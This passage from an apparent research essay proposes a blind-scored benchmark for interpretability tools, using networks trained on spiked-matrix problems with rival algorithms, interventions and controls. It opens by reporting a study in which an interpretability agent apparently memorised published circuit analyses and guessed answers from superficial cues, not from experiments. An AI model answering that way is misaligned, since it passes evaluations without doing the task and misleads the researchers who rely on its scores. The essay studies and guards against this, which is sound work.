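*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built from Claude Opus 4.1, that designs experiments to work out what each component of a circuit does. Its explanations seemed competitive with human ones for six published circuits, but some of the human explanations turned out to be doubtful. For example, earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of 150 new examples.

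The agent also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well, so the scores were a poor measure of the agent's skill at experimenting. Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no human labels, based on whether components with the same description can replace each other. They present it as a first step, since it does not solve all the problems they found.

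Planted data only partly prevent memorisation. An experimenter can draw unlimited new hidden signals, but the best algorithms for the standard problems are in textbooks, so an agent that recognises a spiked matrix could answer "approximate message passing" without examining the network.

### A proposed protocol for the spiked matrix

The following protocol is only a proposal. None of the benchmarks described so far combines a known mechanism with a recovery threshold, though another group may have published one that does.

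The experimenter trains several networks above the threshold, on matrices with N = 400 and λ = 2, and several more below it, with λ = 0.2, drawing a new hidden list for every matrix. Because of the global sign flip, the loss should compare products of pairs of outputs with products of the corresponding pairs of true signs. The experimenter also keeps 99 untrained copies.

The networks trained at λ = 2 should also be run on some matrices at λ = 0.2. They probably still run the algorithm they learned, so a tool that reports that algorithm may be right, but one that reports finding the hidden list must be wrong. A network trained only at λ = 0.2 has had nothing to learn from, so a tool that finds AMP in it has probably based its answer on the task rather than the network.

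The experimenter should list the rival algorithms, including at least PCA, PCA followed by tanh, AMP, naive mean field and AMP with a slightly wrong λ. They should all be run on the same matrices as the network, to find the signs on which they disagree. λ = 2 is a good setting because, by the large-N formulas, PCA and AMP must disagree there on at least 2.6 percent of signs, compared with 1.8 percent at λ = 1.5 and 1.4 percent at λ = 4. At N = 400, 2.6 percent is about ten signs per matrix, so a thousand matrices would give about 10,000 disagreements, which is plenty of evidence.

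As with the filtered trees, the experimenter should also test the networks on data they were not trained for, such as hidden lists of Gaussian numbers, and check whether they make the same errors as AMP.

**Intervention on a predicted quantity.** At each step, AMP subtracts λ(1 − Q) times its previous estimate of a sign from the evidence for that sign. Near the end of a run at λ = 2, Q is about 0.62, so the factor is about 0.76. If the experimenter finds where a network stores its previous estimates and raises the one for a single sign by 0.1, without changing the current estimates, the evidence for that sign should fall by about 0.076 if the network runs AMP, and should not change if it runs naive mean field or PCA by repeated multiplication.

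The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, because an arbitrary disturbance could also change the output. Given what Sutter and colleagues found, the map from activations to estimates should be linear. The changes should also be small enough to keep the activations within their normal range. A null result would not rule out every form of AMP, because a network might apply the same correction without storing the previous estimate separately. Similarly, a transformer can match BP without a downward pass.

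Adding an input that only helps to cancel noise tests whether a tool can detect suppressors. The experimenter sets λ = 0.5, splits the noise W into independent parts A and B with variances 0.75 and 0.25, and gives the network A as a second matrix. Neither matrix is useful alone, because the first is below the threshold and the second is independent of the hidden list. Subtracting the second from the first leaves noise with variance 0.25, which raises the effective λ to 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the best possible squared cosine from 0 to 0.62. A network that comes close to 0.62 must be using the second matrix, so if a tool marks that matrix as irrelevant, its result is wrong.

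**Scoring should be blind.** A tool's operator receives the networks only after the earlier steps are complete, in random order and without labels. The set should include networks with hand-set weights that run PCA or AMP, along with the trained networks whose mechanisms those steps established. The people who wrote the answer key should not have relied on the tool under test. Before the test, everyone should settle the rules for extracting and comparing circuits, including how to break ties.

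The operator should state each claim as a prediction about an intervention nobody has run yet, such as how much the output will change if a certain activation rises by a certain amount. Two explanations that make the same predictions can then receive the same score, so the operator does not have to choose between them.

If the operator also has to name the algorithm, the experimenter can choose each network's type by tossing a coin, so that always answering "AMP" is right half the time on average. With ten networks, the operator needs at least nine correct answers to beat guessing at the 5 percent level.

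| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The tool reports the hidden list at λ = 0.2 | A false positive, or a leak between training and test data |
| The tool reports AMP in untrained networks | It describes the task, or reads structure into random weights |
| The network's signs match PCA's and the tool reports AMP | The tool is wrong about the algorithm |
| The outputs match AMP's but the intervention has no effect | The network reaches AMP's answers by an unknown route, so nobody can score a claim about its mechanism yet |
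| The outputs match none of the rivals | The list of rivals is incomplete, and the network can test only claims about what information is present |
| Outputs and interventions both match AMP, and the tool's blind predictions succeed | Good evidence for the tool on networks of this kind |
| The tool succeeds on hand-set networks and fails on trained ones | It probably depends on unusually tidy weights |

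The protocol could easily stall partway, because the trained networks may match none of the rival accounts. Most of the transformers trained on modular addition, for example, matched neither the Clock nor the Pizza account. The controls would still be useful, because a tool can fail them whatever the trained networks do. But passing them would show only that the tool avoids certain errors.

### Making a network follow AMP or BP

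An experimenter could avoid this risk by using InterpBench's strict form of interchange intervention training to force the mechanism. One part of each layer would represent AMP's current estimate and another its previous one. For BP on trees, the parts could represent the upward and downward messages. If training succeeded, the experimenter would know the mechanism without having to discover it.

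If a swap copies an estimate between two matrices that hide different lists, the estimate is useless for the second matrix, and the network ends up in a state that ordinary inputs never produce. Swapping between two noisy matrices made from the same hidden list would avoid this.

A network trained to follow AMP would have a task that, unlike InterpBench's sorting and counting programs, has a known minimum error above zero and a regime where recovery is impossible. But the network would no longer be evidence of what ordinary training produces. Its weights could be unusual in ways that help or hurt particular tools, and the training might fail, as it often did for Tan and colleagues. Such networks would therefore be most useful as positive controls alongside naturally trained ones. A tool that cannot find AMP in them is unlikely to find it elsewhere, and one that does still has to be tested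 on the naturally trained networks.
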